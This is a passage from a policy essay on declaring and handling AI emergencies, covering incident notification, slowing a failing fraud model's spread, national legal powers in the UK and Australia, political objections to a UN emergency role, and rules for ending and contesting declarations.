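The first notice can be short, but it should describe what has failed, when it started, which AI system officials suspect and what help they need. To send it quickly, countries and companies would need compatible reporting systems, as Truby recommends.

For public messages, Truby recommends authenticated analogue methods such as radio, along with trusted senders and alert templates that governments register in advance. Templates can save a lot of time. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system, partly because it had no correction ready.

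Officials have options short of shutting a model down. Open Forum lists restricting access to it, changing its settings, returning to an earlier version, isolating the affected systems and working with the companies that supply computing power. It also warns that officials need to understand the effects on essential services that use the model. For example, a hospital may rely on the same model as the failing payment processors.

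Slowing a service can give an authority enough time to respond properly. In the invented example, the authority detected the fault after two hours, when it had reached 640 systems, and needed another 12 hours to finish responding. The number of affected systems was then about 7.3 doublings away from 100,000. If officials could immediately stretch the doubling time from 20 minutes to about 99 minutes, the authority would finish just in time. That means cutting the rate of spread by about four-fifths, a large reduction but possibly easier to achieve than a complete stop.

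Manual operation helps whatever the cause of the crisis. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. This works only if the equipment still allows manual control and enough people know how to use it, and a country that has let an AI system replace its control room staff can't quickly reverse that.

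### Gaps in national powers

Most of these measures require national law. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank, found that British officials lack the powers they would need in an AI emergency. The UK does have a broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Such damage includes disruption to the supply of money, so the payments failure could qualify.

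But ministers have never used this part of the act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. To use it against an AI developer, they would have to write new rules during the emergency and satisfy themselves that existing law wasn't enough. The developer might also be based in California. The Centre's proposed powers over information-sharing and public access to models would give officials narrower, more practical tools, at least for companies within reach of British courts.

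Australia's crisis framework assigns a leader and a plan to each listed hazard, but Open Forum argues that AI incidents don't fit any of them. The closest is a cyber incident, which affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone in making a biological weapon affects none of these. Australia's infrastructure law also doesn't treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, so officials may have no clear authority over the companies they need.

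The proposed solution is a dedicated AI crisis plan, with developers, data centre operators and safety experts getting to know Australia's crisis officials before anything happens. The government plans to use its existing framework, and there is a reasonable case for that, because a separate AI plan would let officials argue over which plan applies when nobody knows the cause of an event. Still, the response to the payments failure could start under the cyber plan, and the AI plan could add people and powers once there was specific evidence that AI was involved.

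Open Forum's definition of an AI crisis should not include the word "frontier". It covers threats to public safety or national security that involve a "frontier AI system", so it would probably exclude the payment processors' fraud model.

The US government prefers to cooperate with AI companies. At an event in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Cooperation can be faster than a legal order when a company wants to help, but an emergency plan also has to work when the company refuses or can't be reached.

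### Political objections

The UN has already had a dispute about who may declare a global emergency. In 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", such as pandemics or a major disruption to digital networks, and he gave more detail in 2023. The platform would be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others. The secretary-general would decide when to activate it after consulting governments. Critics argued that the proposal would let an unelected official declare an emergency and expand the UN's authority without countries' consent.

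Guterres answered that the platform would be temporary and would respect national sovereignty. Governments weren't fully persuaded, and in their 2024 Pact for the Future they asked the secretary-general only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing authority.

The critics have a point even if the coordinator can't give orders, since a declaration alone can scare off investors and tourists. The arrangement above partly answers them, because the coordinator can't declare a crisis unless an affected government starts the process. But Kenya could still start the process over a Canadian company's model, and Canada might see that as interference. Canada should be able to present its evidence before the coordinator decides, as an affected country can at WHO, but it shouldn't have a veto.

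Governments misusing emergency powers at home may be a greater danger. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament responded to COVID-19 by letting the government rule by decree with no end date. It revoked those powers in June, but the government declared another emergency in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. An AI emergency could give a government an excuse to suspend a chatbot that voters were using to check the government's claims before an election.

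A closed list of measures would help limit abuse, because a minister could then suspend a named service but not, for example, postpone an election. Requiring specific evidence against a particular system would also help. Neither safeguard would stop a government that ignores its own courts, but such a government could do harm without an international definition of a crisis.

People who want stronger AI rules also have a reason to exaggerate. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, but they see one as a possible opportunity for international agreements. Others might be tempted to declare a crisis to get a treaty, and opponents of the treaty might be tempted to deny a real one. The people who judge whether an event meets the definition should therefore have no part in negotiating the rules that follow.

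Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. That concern has some merit, because many leading AI companies are American. They would receive many of the emergency orders, and a rival government could use a false alarm to hold them back.

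The best reply is that a declaration creates no permanent rules for companies, and that the United States has already accepted the idea of incident alerts by agreeing to the channel with China. The United States could join the notification system and decide whether to follow any recommendation to suspend a service. This would be much weaker than a binding system, but Kenya would still know whom to call.

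Another objection is that planning for crises is the wrong priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. In the payments example, resilience would mean backups that don't share a fraud model and shops that can still take cash. These protections work without a declaration and also help during ordinary outages. A government with money for either crisis planning or resilience, but not both, should probably fund resilience.

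The two are compatible, though. Better backups shorten a government's response time, so fewer events meet the speed clause. But backups take years to build, and some will fail anyway. Naming a contact person and agreeing on a threshold cost very little in comparison, and poorer countries that can't afford many backups will need both more.

### Ending a crisis

Review dates alone may not end an emergency. WHO's committee reviews each emergency regularly, but the polio emergency that WHO declared in May 2014 was still in force more than a decade later. That may well be justified for polio, since eradicating it requires a long campaign, but suspending a company's product for ten years would be much harder to defend.

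An AI declaration should therefore expire after seven days unless the coordinator finds, on current evidence, that all three conditions still hold. Similarly, regulations made under the UK's emergency law lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days.

The crisis can end before all the damage is repaired. Suppose that on the second day Kenya gets working backups and the false alerts stop, but one payment card in twenty still fails. If Kenya can handle the remaining failures alone, the event no longer meets the speed clause, and the banks can finish the repairs under ordinary rules. Individual measures may need different end dates. The fraud model should stay suspended only until engineers have fixed it, but companies should keep the logs for months because courts and investigators will want them.

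Affected governments, the developer, its home government and customers who have lost a service should all be able to contest a declaration. WHO's rules let an affected country propose ending an emergency and make its case to the committee. For AI, experts who took no part in the original advice could answer a challenge within 48 hours. National courts would hear challenges to particular measures, since national governments order those measures. A suspension should normally stay in force while a court considers it, because otherwise a developer could restart a dangerous service just by filing a lawsuit.

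All of these people need to know the evidence to make a good case. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, WHO kept the names of most of its emergency committee members secret until the emergency was over. It wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy fed suspicions that drug companies had influenced them. The coordinator should publish the experts' names, their financial interests and as much of the evidence as security allows.

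Developers will also ask who pays when a suspension turns out to be a mistake. If governments had to compensate them every time, officials would wait for near certainty, even though acting at a probability of 8 percent can be worthwhile. Never paying would give officials little reason to be careful. A compromise is to pay only when officials had no specific evidence against the system, or kept it suspended after the evidence had cleared it.
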